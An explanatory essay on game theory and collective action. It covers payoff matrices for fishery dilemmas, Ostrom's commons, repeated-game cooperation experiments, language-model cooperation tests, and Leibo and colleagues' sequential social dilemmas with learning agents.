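# Matrix games as models of collective action, and what time and incomplete information add

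## Social dilemmas and the payoff matrix

Collective action is action that several people take together towards a shared goal, such as keeping a river clean or leaving enough fish in the sea to breed. Economists, political scientists, psychologists and biologists all study it, largely because it often fails even when everyone would have gained from it. Many of these failures are social dilemmas, in which each person gains by not cooperating, or is afraid to cooperate, though all do better if all cooperate. The theory of social dilemmas draws heavily on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. The most familiar tool of game theory is the payoff matrix, a small table of numbers.

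Fishing is a common example of a social dilemma. In *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom described the Georges Bank, a fishing ground about 150 miles off New England. By 1989 boats were landing a quarter of the cod, flounder and haddock they had landed there in the 1960s. Everyone knew that overfishing was the cause, but the people concerned could not agree on a remedy. The National Academies' *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) explains that a single crew hesitates to hold back because, if its neighbours fish on regardless, the stock collapses anyway and the crew has lost its share of the catch in the meantime.

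### A fishery as a table

Suppose two boats fish the same bay. Before the season, each crew decides either to keep to an agreed catch limit, which counts as cooperating, or to catch all it can, which counts as defecting. Neither crew knows the other's decision when it makes its own. The table below gives the profits, with the first boat's listed first in each cell.

| | Second boat keeps to the limit | Second boat overfishes |
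|---|---|---|
| **First boat keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First boat overfishes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the second crew keeps to the limit, the first earns 3 by doing the same and 4 by overfishing. If the second crew overfishes, the first earns 0 by keeping to the limit and 1 by overfishing. Overfishing therefore earns more whatever the other crew does, and game theorists call such a choice dominant. Both crews can work this out, so both overfish and earn 1 each, when they could have earned 3 each by keeping to the limit. Neither can earn more by changing its choice alone, which makes the outcome a Nash equilibrium. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best-known matrix game. A matrix game is any game in which each player picks one action, all at the same time, and a table gives the payoffs.

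Four letters stand for the four payoffs a player can get. R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3 here), P the punishment for mutual defection (1), S the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating alone (0), and T the temptation, the payoff for defecting alone (4). Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call a matrix game a social dilemma when its payoffs meet four conditions:

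1. R > P: both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. R > S: a player would rather cooperate with a cooperator than with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. Either T > R, called greed, or P > S, called fear.

The third condition is the least obvious. If T were 7 in the fishery and nothing else changed, the boats could take turns overfishing, a year at a time, and average 3.5 each. Mutual restraint, at 3 each, would no longer be the best they could do together.

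*Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* uses "greed" for the payoff difference T − R and "fear" for P − S, without claiming that anybody feels either. The difference R − P is what each player gains from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport defined an index of cooperation as R − P divided by the sum of all three differences, which equals T − S. For the two boats the index is 2/4, or 0.5. In Ostrom's example, two herders share a meadow and receive 10 each if both limit their animals, 0 each if neither does, and 11 and −1 if only one does. The index there is 10/12, or about 0.83. Defection is dominant in both games, but the herders each lose ten units by trying to gain one extra, so they have much more reason to look for a way out of the dilemma.

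### Three dilemmas and their motives

The Prisoner's Dilemma contains both greed and fear, while two other classic games each contain only one of them. The payoffs below come from Leibo and colleagues, again with the first player's payoff first.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only the second defects | Only the first defects | Both defect | Motive to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3, 3 | 0, 4 | 4, 0 | 1, 1 | greed and fear |
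| Chicken | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | greed |
| Stag Hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | fear |

Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. In the bay, it would describe a fish stock fragile enough to collapse if both boats overfish. A crew then does better to overfish if it expects the other to hold back, but to hold back if it is sure the other will overfish, because holding back then gives it a payoff of 1 and overfishing gives it 0.

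The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau's story about hunters who can catch a stag together or a small animal alone. Similarly, two fishing crews might share a large net that takes both boats to haul, while either could go line-fishing alone. If one crew turns up to haul the net, the other has no reason to desert it, because hauling together gives a payoff of 4 and line-fishing gives 3. The risk for each crew is that it turns up and the other doesn't.

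Suppose one crew believes the other will cooperate with probability p. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating earns 4p on average and defecting earns 1 + 2p, so cooperating is better when p is above one half. In Chicken these payoffs are swapped, so defecting is better when p is above one half. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 1 + 3p, so defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever the crew believes. Trust alone can therefore solve a Stag Hunt, but it does not change the incentives in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and in Chicken it gives a crew a reason to exploit the other by defecting.

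Researchers have not always counted all three games as social dilemmas. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) required that defecting yield a higher payoff no matter what the others do, which leaves only the Prisoner's Dilemma and its relatives. *The psychology of social dilemmas* (Van Lange, Joireman and colleagues, 2013) requires only that defecting sometimes tempt each person and that everyone end up worse off if all defect. It also includes time in the definition, since the individual often gains at once while the group loses years later. The four inequalities follow this broader definition of temptation but leave out time.

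The three tables are also closely related. *From Tragedy to Win-win* (Bruns, 2018) shows that swapping the two highest payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma produces a Stag Hunt, and that swapping the two lowest produces Chicken. If the harbour fined a boat 1.5 units for overfishing alone, T would drop from 4 to 2.5, below R, and the crews would face a problem of trust instead of temptation. Much practical work on shared resources changes the game in this way without trying to change the players.

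### From two players to many

Most real dilemmas involve more than two people, and the usual model for them is the public goods game. Each of five people receives 10 units and decides how many to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among all five, whoever paid. A player's payoff is then

10 − (own contribution) + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added up).

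A player who gives one unit gets back 0.4, which is the multiplier of 2 divided by the five players, while the group as a whole receives 2. If all five give everything, each ends with 20. If nobody gives, each keeps 10. If one player keeps everything while the other four give everything, that player ends with 26 and the others with 16 each. A player who gives everything while the others give nothing ends with 4.

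The same conflict arises for any multiplier greater than 1 and smaller than the number of players, as *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (2026) sets out. If the multiplier is below 1, giving reduces the group's total payoff. When it exceeds the number of players, the giver's share of the multiplied gift is larger than the gift itself, so the dilemma disappears.

Dawes wrote the many-player case as two inequalities. Let D(k) be what a defector earns when k others cooperate, and C(k + 1) what that person would have earned by joining them. A dilemma requires that D(k) > C(k + 1) for every k and that everyone earns more when all cooperate than when none do. In the five-person game with all-or-nothing gifts, D(k) is 10 + 4k and C(k + 1) is 4 + 4k, so keeping the money is always better by 6. Dawes also described a "take some" game with the same structure, in which each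 of three players holds up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1, while a red chip earns its holder $3 and costs all three players $1 each. Three blue chips leave everyone with $1 and three red chips leave everyone with nothing, but each player always earns more by choosing red. Dawes compared choosing red to deciding to pollute.

Whether larger groups are worse off depends on whether each member's benefit shrinks as members join. If the multiplier stays at 2 while the group grows from five to twenty, the giver's return on each unit contributed falls from 0.4 to 0.1, so giving requires a larger sacrifice. But an experimenter can also hold the personal return fixed. In *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms*, groups of 10 and groups of 100 both played with a personal return of 0.3, and theory predicts that selfish players contribute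 nothing at either size.

People do contribute in public goods experiments. In *How the incentive to contribute affects contributions* (2020), players met new partners in each of ten rounds and gave more as the personal return rose from about 0.37 to 0.55, after which the increase tailed off. Average giving peaked at roughly 63% of the maximum. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024), by contrast, people decided only once, and doubling the return from 0.4 to 0.8 moved average contributions by less than one percentage point. A payoff table describes incentives, so predicting behaviour from it also requires an assumption about what people care about. Dawes made the same point by separating payoffs from utilities, the values people put on outcomes, which may reflect conscience or concern for others.

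A fishery is a common-pool resource, a stock that is hard to fence off and that each person's use reduces. Ostrom contrasted such resources with public goods in her second chapter, *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*. One person's use of a weather forecast, a public good, leaves it intact for everyone else, but a fish that one boat lands is gone for the others. Public goods and common-pool resources both tempt people to free-ride, that is, to benefit without contributing, because it is hard to keep anyone out. But only the common-pool resource can run out, and it lasts as long as people on average take no more than nature replaces, so this year's catch affects how much there is to catch next year. Dawes noticed that experiments with a pool that refills itself did not fit well with the rest, and wrote that they defied "a simple mathematical description".

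### How the table became the standard picture

The Prisoner's Dilemma began as a test of game theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) entry, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation, an American military research institute, had two colleagues play a game of this form one hundred times in early 1950 to see whether real players would settle on the Nash equilibrium. The mathematician Albert Tucker then supplied the story for an audience of psychologists. Two prisoners sit in separate cells, and each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both are worse off if both confess than if both stay silent. Rapoport and Albert Chammah's 1965 book of experiments made the game a laboratory standard. Ostrom cites a count, made about 15 years before she wrote, of more than 2,000 papers on it.

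Also in 1965, the economist Mancur Olson published *The Logic of Collective Action*, which argued against the belief that people with a common interest will naturally act on it. Unless a group is quite small, or something such as coercion makes its members act, he wrote, "rational, self-interested individuals will not act to achieve their common or group interests". Ostrom notes that this claim became known as the zero contribution thesis. She thought the book less gloomy than its reputation, because Olson left the question open for middle-sized groups, where others can notice what each member does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Free Rider Problem*, the political theorist Russell Hardin identified Olson's logic in 1971 as a Prisoner's Dilemma with many players.

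The most famous version is by a different Hardin, the biologist Garrett Hardin. *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968) borrows a scenario from an 1833 pamphlet by William Forster Lloyd, in which a pasture is open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal gains nearly all of its value, +1, but bears only a fraction of the −1 in damage from the extra grazing. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals until the pasture is ruined. Hardin applied the argument to the oceans, pollution and, above all, population growth.

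Dawes corrected Hardin's arithmetic in a footnote, noting that the total damage must exceed the herdsman's gain of 1, or the group loses nothing. Suppose ten bulls on a pasture weigh 1,000 pounds each, and an eleventh brings all of them down to 900. The herdsman who added it now has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, while the pasture as a whole carries 9,900 pounds instead of 10,000. The pasture also needs some adjustment to fit the Prisoner's Dilemma. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, cooperating means keeping one's only cow off the land. Total benefit then peaks well before everyone cooperates, because universal cooperation leaves the pasture unused.

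### Time, information and uncertainty

The simplest way to add time to a matrix game is to make it a repeated game, in which the same players face the same payoffs each round. Under some conditions, this is enough to sustain cooperation. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a payoff one round later is worth now. At 0.9, a profit of 3 next season is worth 2.7 today, and the same profit every season forever, starting now, is worth 30. Ostrom expected inshore fishers who hope their grandchildren will work the same water to discount the future much less than the owners of large trawlers, who can move along the coast when the fish run out.

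In a repeated game the payoff matrix stays the same every round, but a fishery changes as boats fish it. The current condition of a game is its state, which here means the number of fish and the position of the boats. A Markov game is one whose state can change with the players' actions and affect later payoffs. Each player needs a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation the player can observe, such as "stop at the limit unless the other boat went over it last week". A matrix game is the special case with one state that every player sees in full. Leibo and colleagues object that matrix games treat cooperation as a single choice, whereas in real dilemmas it is a property of policies.

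Players may also lack knowledge in two ways. Incomplete information means not knowing some fixed fact about the game, such as how fast cod breed or how much the other crew needs the money. Partial observation means seeing only part of the current state or of what others have done. A crew may know exactly how cod breed but be unable to count the cod in the bay or see what the other boat landed last night. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a poor guide to how much this can matter, because a player needs to know only their own payoffs to see that defection is dominant. In Chicken and the Stag Hunt, the right choice depends on what the other player is likely to do, and so on what one knows about them.

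Uncertainty about events also comes in degrees. Under risk, people know what may happen and how likely it is, as when storms have closed the bay in one season out of ten for a century. Under ambiguity, they know what may happen but not the odds, as with a new fleet that may or may not arrive. Unknown unknowns are events that nobody knew were possible, such as a disease that no one has yet seen in fish. Policy writers use "deep uncertainty" for situations in which the probabilities, or even the list of possible events, are unknown.

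The standard table leaves out most of this because it has one moment of choice, payoffs that everyone knows, and a complete list of outcomes. Ostrom thought such models were powerful because they capture something common to many different problems, but dangerous as a basis for policy when people treat the assumptions as facts about a particular fishery. What does the table lose by leaving out time, hidden information and surprise, and does the loss change the conclusions?

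## The view that small matrix games are enough

Defenders of small matrix games argue that they leave out very little. A row or column can represent a plan for a whole game, so even a long game can be written as a matrix. When a matrix describes only one encounter, repeating the game lets future encounters affect present choices. Small games also predict much of what people do in experiments, and they have so few parts that a researcher can change one and observe the effect. These claims hold up fairly well, but they have limits, which the defenders themselves have often been the first to find.

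### Whole plans instead of single moves

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, described how to turn a game of many moves into a table. Each player chooses a strategy, which is a complete plan covering every situation the player could face. If both crews gave a harbour master sealed plans before the season, the harbour master could work out the whole season from them. The players therefore make a single simultaneous choice, and the table of results is an ordinary matrix game, called the normal form. The table can also account for chance. If storms close the bay in one season out of ten, each cell holds an average profit.

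Suppose the second boat in the fragile bay from the game of Chicken leaves port later and sees what the first has done. The first crew still has two plans, but the second now has four, because it must decide how to respond to each of the first crew's choices.

| | Second keeps to the limit regardless | Second overfishes regardless | Second copies the first | Second does the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
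| **First boat keeps to the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **First boat overfishes** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |

One Nash equilibrium of this table rests on an empty threat. If the second crew plans to overfish regardless, the first does best to hold back, and the second earns 4. But if the first crew overfished anyway, the second would hold back, because that would earn it 1 instead of 0. Theorists reach this conclusion by backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first. The table does not show the order of moves, but it is enough to show that the threat is empty. Doing the opposite of whatever the first crew does always earns the second crew at least as much as any other plan, and it earns more than each of them in at least one case. Once the second crew discards the other plans, the first earns 1 by holding back and 4 by overfishing, so it overfishes, as backward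 induction predicts.

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, gave this idea a general form. They argued that a self-enforcing solution should agree with backward induction, survive the repeated removal of inferior plans, and stay the same across different descriptions of essentially the same game. They proved that every game has at least one set of equilibria that meets all three conditions. *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games* later identified, within the table, counterparts of the smaller games that theorists usually read off a tree of moves. Work in this line continues with *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025), which requires that every solution of the table include a result that fits backward induction in the tree.

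*The normal form is not sufficient* disputes the traditional defence of the table, that players lose nothing by fixing their plans simultaneously at the start. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, grant that a table without duplicate plans contains all the strategically relevant information, but they show that one cannot always reconstruct the tree of moves from it. This may not matter to someone who only wants to predict the result, but it matters to a harbour master who is thinking of changing who sails first or who sees whose catch, since those are features of the tree.

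The more practical problem is the size of the table. Suppose a crew's plan may depend on everything both boats have done. Over two seasons, the crew needs one decision for the first season and one for each of the four ways that season could turn out. With two options per decision, these five decisions give 2⁵ = 32 plans. A third season adds 16 possible histories, for a total of 21 decisions and 2²¹ = 2,097,152 plans per crew. The table for two crews would then have more than four trillion cells.

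Theorists can shrink the table by merging plans that always lead to the same result. For instance, a crew that overfishes in the first season doesn't need instructions for what to do after holding back. Merging leaves 8 plans for two seasons and 128 for three, but for ten seasons the number of plans still has 308 digits. The full table is mathematically well defined but too large to use. In practice, researchers compare a few plans, and the answer depends on which ones they pick.

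### Repetition and the folk theorem

Modellers usually avoid the giant table by repeating a small one. In the first bay, R is 3, S is 0, T is 4 and P is 1, and the same two boats now fish there every season, with no known end. Each crew plays grim trigger, which means it keeps to the limit until the other boat overfishes, then overfishes forever.

Write δ for the discount factor. A crew that always keeps to the limit earns 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A crew that overfishes now earns 4 this season and 1 in every later season, which adds up to 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when

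3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, so δ must be at least 1/3. At a discount factor of 0.5, restraint is worth 6 and overfishing 5, but at 0.2, restraint is worth 3.75 and overfishing 4.25. The punishment is also credible, because once each crew expects the other to overfish, neither gains by holding back alone. For any Prisoner's Dilemma, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P). For Ostrom's two herders, who earn 10 each by cooperating and 11 by cheating alone, it is 1/11.

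The folk theorem extends this result. If players are patient enough, an equilibrium without empty threats can deliver any average payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some mixture of the table's cells produces them, and individually rational if each player gets at least what that player could secure whatever the other did, which in the bay is 1. Mutual restraint at 3 each and permanent overfishing at 1 each both qualify. So does a pattern in which the first boat overfishes every other season while the second always holds back, for averages of 3.5 and 1.5.

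Jean Tirole called this abundance of equilibria "an embarrassment of riches". The folk theorem shows that rational players need not defect, but it allows so many outcomes that almost any steady pattern of play fits. Besides patience, its basic version assumes that everyone sees every past move and that the payoff table stays the same each season, whereas a fish stock changes with the catch. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) stresses that cooperation in large populations also depends on who meets whom, what each person knows, and which rewards and punishments are feasible.

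### What players do in the laboratory

Experiments may show which equilibrium people reach when theory does not single one out. An experimenter cannot run a game forever, so after each round a computer usually determines at random whether the game continues. A 0.75 chance of another round then serves as a discount factor of 0.75. The early results were discouraging. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan had people play one repeated game per condition against a programmed opponent. Raising the chance of another round from 0.105 to 0.895 raised first-round cooperation only from 19% to 36%.

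*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 later papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices. In most of these experiments, participants played many repeated games in a row, usually with a new partner each time, so they had a chance to learn. Roth and Murnighan's game is identical to the first bay's if the payoffs are rescaled so that mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1. The survey's estimates of the percentage of people who cooperate in the first round of that game are as follows.

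| Experience | 0.105 chance of another round | 0.5 chance | 0.895 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First repeated game | 49 | 55 | 62 |
| Seventh | 30 | 49 | 69 |
| Fifteenth | 20 | 50 | 81 |

At a chance of 0.105, which is below the threshold of 1/3, cooperation declines as people learn, while well above the threshold it grows. Papers that Dal Bó and Fréchette had co-authored supplied 67% of the choices, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó ran a sharper test by comparing games that end at random with games that have the same expected length and a known last round. In theory, cooperation unravels backward from a known last round, although doubt about a partner's motives can sustain some cooperation. He found significantly more cooperation when the end was random.

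The equilibrium condition is still a weak guide to whether people cooperate. By the fifteenth game, 17% cooperated in the first round where cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 53% where it could. The 53% is an average over very different treatments. In one, with a 0.875 chance of another round, people cooperated at very high rates. In another, with a 0.75 chance, hardly anyone cooperated, although cooperation was again a possible equilibrium. The loss from cooperating alone was 8 times the gain from mutual cooperation (R − P) in the second treatment and 1/3 of it in the first. The threshold formula leaves out this loss because it assumes that the partner starts by cooperating.

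To take account of it, researchers compare just two plans, always defecting and grim trigger. In the bay with a discount factor of 0.5, two grim-trigger crews earn 6 each over the whole game and two defecting crews earn 2 each. If one crew defects and the other plays grim trigger, the defector earns 5 and the other crew 1. These four totals form a Stag Hunt. With repetition, a crew no longer gains by defecting against a cooperator, but it still has to trust that the other crew will cooperate. If it believes that the other will play grim trigger with probability p, it expects to earn 1 + 5p by cooperating and 2 + 3p by defecting, so defecting is better whenever p is below one half.

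That cut-off is the size of the "basin of attraction of always defect", the share of possible beliefs at which a player does better by always defecting. Let g be (T − R)/(R − P) and ℓ be (P − S)/(R − P). When cooperation can be an equilibrium, the size of the basin is

(1 − δ)ℓ / [1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)].

For the bay, where g and ℓ are both 0.5, this simplifies to (1 − δ)/(2δ). The basin covers every belief at a discount factor of 1/3, half at 0.5, and about 6% at 0.9. For the two treatments with such different results, the formula gives about 0.05 and 0.8. In the survey's data, first-round cooperation in the fifteenth game averaged 63% where the basin covered at most half of beliefs and 20% where it covered more. Cooperation kept rising as the basin shrank below half.

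Experiments also ease the worry about millions of plans, because people seem to use only a few. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared estimates for 17 treatments and found that always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move) together made up most of the plans in 15 of them and at least 70% in 11. Most of these figures come from fitting a list of candidate plans to people's choices, which can mislead if a popular plan is missing from the list. Asking participants to write down their plans gave similar results.

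*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the basin still predicts behaviour in larger groups. Each player earned $20 a round if everybody cooperated and $11 if everybody defected. A player who defected while all the others cooperated earned an extra $9 in some treatments and $1 in others, and a player who cooperated while anyone else defected lost the same amount. Another round followed with probability 3/4.

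With one partner and $9 at stake, cooperating pays if the partner is at least 1/3 likely to cooperate. In a group of four, all three others must cooperate. If each does so independently with probability p, the chance that all three do is p³, which reaches 1/3 when p is about 0.69. With $1 at stake, the required chance that all the others cooperate falls to 1/27. A group of four then has the same basin as the original pair, and a group of ten has the same basin as four players with $9 at stake. The table gives cooperation rates in the last five of twenty games.

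| Group size and stake | Basin | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 players, $9 | 0.33 | 50.3% | 45.0% |
| 4 players, $1 | 0.33 | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| 4 players, $9 | 0.69 | 3.5% | 0.6% |
| 10 players, $1 | 0.69 | 35.7% | 18.5% |

In later rounds the basin separates the cooperative groups from the uncooperative ones, though the two groups with a basin of 0.69 differ noticeably. It predicts first moves much less well, and these differ by 29 percentage points between the first two rows. It also fails to predict cooperation when people can talk. Boczoń and colleagues let groups of four with $9 at stake chat before each game, and first-round cooperation rose from almost zero to almost 99%, with 81% in later rounds. When they cut the chance of another round to one half, where cooperation is only barely an equilibrium, cooperation in later rounds was 4.4% despite the chat. So talking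 can remove doubt about what others will do, but it did not sustain cooperation when the chance of another round was too low.

All of these experiments are designed to meet the theory's assumptions. The payoffs stay fixed, and everyone knows both the payoffs and the chance of another round. The results are good evidence that the theory works when its assumptions hold, but they don't show how often those assumptions hold in a fishery.

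### Changing one thing at a time

Defenders of small matrix games see simplicity as an advantage in itself. Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014), in *Social Dilemmas and Cooperation*, argue that formal modelling requires modellers to state every assumption, which makes the predictions testable and shows what to revise when they fail. They start from an isolated dilemma in which selfish, rational players defect. If such players cooperate, the explanation must lie in a larger game around the dilemma, whose parts a modeller can add separately.

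Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, did this with language models as the players. They used four small games: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game, and the Traveler's Dilemma, in which two players each name a price and the lower bidder gets a bonus at the other's expense. Six models, all from 2024 or 2025, received instructions to maximise their own points. The researchers left the games unchanged and added one of four mechanisms:

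- **Repetition:** the same players meet again with probability 0.8 and see the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** players change partners every round but see the new partner's record. In a longer version they also see the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation:** players may hand their decision to a third party whose rule everyone knows, such as "cooperate if all have delegated, otherwise defect".
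- **Contracts:** players may agree on payments to each other that depend on what each does.

In the bay, the harbour fine of 1.5 for overfishing alone still left the crews with a problem of trust. If a contract instead makes the offender pay the 1.5 to the other crew, a crew that holds back alone earns 1.5, more than the 1 it would get by overfishing too. Each crew then earns more by keeping to the limit, whatever the other does.

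Tewolde and colleagues proved that all four mechanisms can support full cooperation in equilibrium. For repetition and the longer version of reputation, this holds when the chance of further rounds is high enough. Universal defection remains an equilibrium under all four. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect one mechanism to beat another, but the results differed widely. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which the models that earned more became more common over 1,000 steps.

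| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, longer records | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Because the underlying games never changed, the differences must come from the mechanisms or from how well the models handled them, and this is the kind of comparison that defenders of small matrix games promise. Some findings also contradict the theory, which is useful. Longer records gave no benefit, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma reputation worked better when further rounds were less likely, although a shorter future should weaken the incentive to protect a reputation. The averages for repetition, mediation and contracts vary widely from game to game, so their order is less certain than the gap between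 all three and reputation. All the players were language models, so the ranking may not hold for people. Tewolde and colleagues left games with many moves in a changing environment to future work.

### When the model replaces the case

When Ostrom warned against treating a model's assumptions as facts, she was criticizing people who used matrix games as metaphors. They noticed one or two similarities between a real fishery and the model and assumed that the rest followed. In *Reflections on the commons* she quoted a 1980 speech by Canada's fisheries minister, Roméo LeBlanc, who said that when everybody fishes as he wants, "you end up destroying your neighbour and yourself". The speech implied that all Canadian fisheries worked that way, which Ostrom called empirically incorrect. The sociologist Peter Kollock, who surveyed research on social dilemmas in 1998, also objected to using the models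 as metaphors.

The same models had also led analysts to opposite policies, each offered as the only way out. One camp wanted central government to control shared resources, and the other wanted to divide them into private property. Ostrom used small games of her own to show that the first camp had assumed an accurate enforcement agency. Suppose an agency fines herders 2 units for overgrazing and never makes a mistake. If one herder cooperates, the other earns 10 by cooperating and 9 by overgrazing, and the dilemma disappears. If the agency is right only 70% of the time, it misses some offenders and fines some innocent herders. When one herder cooperates, the other now earns 9.4 on average by cooperating and 9.6 by overgrazing. Both overgraze again and end up with −1.4 each, worse than the 0 they would have had with no agency. In this game, the fine works only if the agency is right more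 than 75% of the time.

Ostrom's alternative was a game in which the herders negotiate their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. The agreement is worth making as long as each herder's share of the cost is below 10, the gain from cooperating. Herders who use the same meadow every year tend to know how many animals it can feed and to notice when a neighbour cheats, so they may not need to hire monitors. Many people who share a meadow or a bay can change the terms they face, unlike the prisoners in Tucker's story, who have to accept the prosecutor's. A table with fixed payoffs leaves out this possibility, which Ostrom included by adding a move to the game.

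## The view that cooperation is a course of action, not a single choice

Ostrom's herders could add a move to their game, but making that move took no time or skill. Keeping to a catch limit takes both, because a crew has to watch its landings for months, decide what to do when the other boat is out of sight, and avoid filling the hold by accident. In 2017 Leibo and colleagues based their argument against matrix games on this point. They trained software agents to play two small video games, worked out payoff tables for each game, and argued that the tables left out a difference that changed how much the agents cooperated.

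### Five omissions

Leibo and colleagues named five features of real dilemmas that matrix games ignore:

1. Dilemmas extend over time.
2. Cooperation and defection are properties of policies, not of single actions.
3. Cooperation can come in degrees.
4. Players choose only roughly at the same time, so what one player has started to do can influence the other.
5. Players have only partial information about the state of the world and about each other's activities.

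Fishing has all five features. Whether lowering a net counts as cooperation or defection depends on how much the crew has already caught. A crew can exceed its limit by one crate or by a hundred. If one crew loads extra nets at the quay, a second crew can see this and do the same before either has caught a fish. Once both are at sea, neither knows exactly how much the other is catching.

Defenders of the table can answer most of the points on this list, because a row can represent a plan for a whole season. But the full table is too large to use, so modellers keep a few rows and label one of them "cooperate". The 2017 argument is about what this leaves out.

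### A game with a changing state

To describe the longer game exactly, Leibo and colleagues used a partially observable Markov game. For two players it has these parts:

- A set of states, each written s.
- An observation function O(s, i), which gives player i's view of state s.
- A set of actions for each player.
- A transition function τ(s′ | s, a₁, a₂), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the players choose actions a₁ and a₂ in state s.
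- A reward function rᵢ(s, a₁, a₂) for each player, which gives that player's payoff at that step.

A policy πᵢ(a | o) gives the probability that player i takes action a when its current view is o. Once both players have a policy, player i's long-run payoff from a starting state s₀ is

Vᵢ(s₀) = E[rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + δ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + δ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + …].

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ is the pair of actions the players take at that step, δ is the discount factor, and E is the average over all random outcomes. If a player earns 1 at steps 0, 10 and 20 and nothing at other steps, and δ is 0.99, the long-run payoff is 1 + 0.90 + 0.82, or about 2.72.

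According to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), most research on learning agents with mixed motives uses games of this kind, in which players see only part of the state.

### From trained policies to a payoff table

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game and two separate sets of policies, one cooperative and one defecting. For a given starting state and one policy from each set, R is each player's long-run payoff when both follow the cooperative policy, and P is the payoff when both follow the defecting one. When one player cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator gets S and the defector gets T. The Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if, for at least some starting states, these four payoffs satisfy the four inequalities that define a dilemma in a matrix game.

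The table of these numbers is the empirical payoff matrix. Leibo and colleagues estimated it as follows:

1. Train pairs of agents in many versions of the game, some of which encourage peaceful behaviour and some aggressive behaviour.
2. Put the policies from one extreme into the cooperating set and those from the other extreme into the defecting set.
3. Choose the version of the game to classify.
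4. Draw a cooperating and a defecting policy for each player, and play one episode for each of the four pairings.
5. Enter the rewards in the matching cells, then repeat with new draws until the averages settle.
6. Check the four inequalities.

Suppose the averages are R = 30, S = 12, T = 36 and P = 18. Then T − R and P − S are both 6, and 2R (60) is greater than T + S (48), so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes the dilemma as "not assumed but measured". The four numbers are averages from play, whereas a modeller who starts with a matrix has to choose them.

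### Gathering and Wolfpack

Each agent in the 2017 experiments was a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the long-run payoff of every available action from the agent's current view. After taking action a with view o, earning reward r and seeing a new view o′, the agent adjusted its estimate Q(o, a) towards r + δ max Q(o′, a′), the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It acted entirely at random at the start of training, but by the end it did so only a tenth of the time and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. The two agents learned separately, and each treated the other as part of the environment. By default, each network had two hidden layers of 32 units, which is tiny by later standards.

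In Gathering, two agents move around a grid and collect apples worth 1 each. An agent sees 15 squares ahead and 10 to each side. When it takes an apple, another grows in the same place after a fixed number of steps. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hitting the other agent earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself.

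Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to regrow and how long a removed agent stayed out. They measured aggression as the number of shots per step while both agents were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents fired often where apples were scarce or removal lasted long, and less where apples were plentiful or removal was brief. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the rate of fire changed with further learning, it almost always rose.

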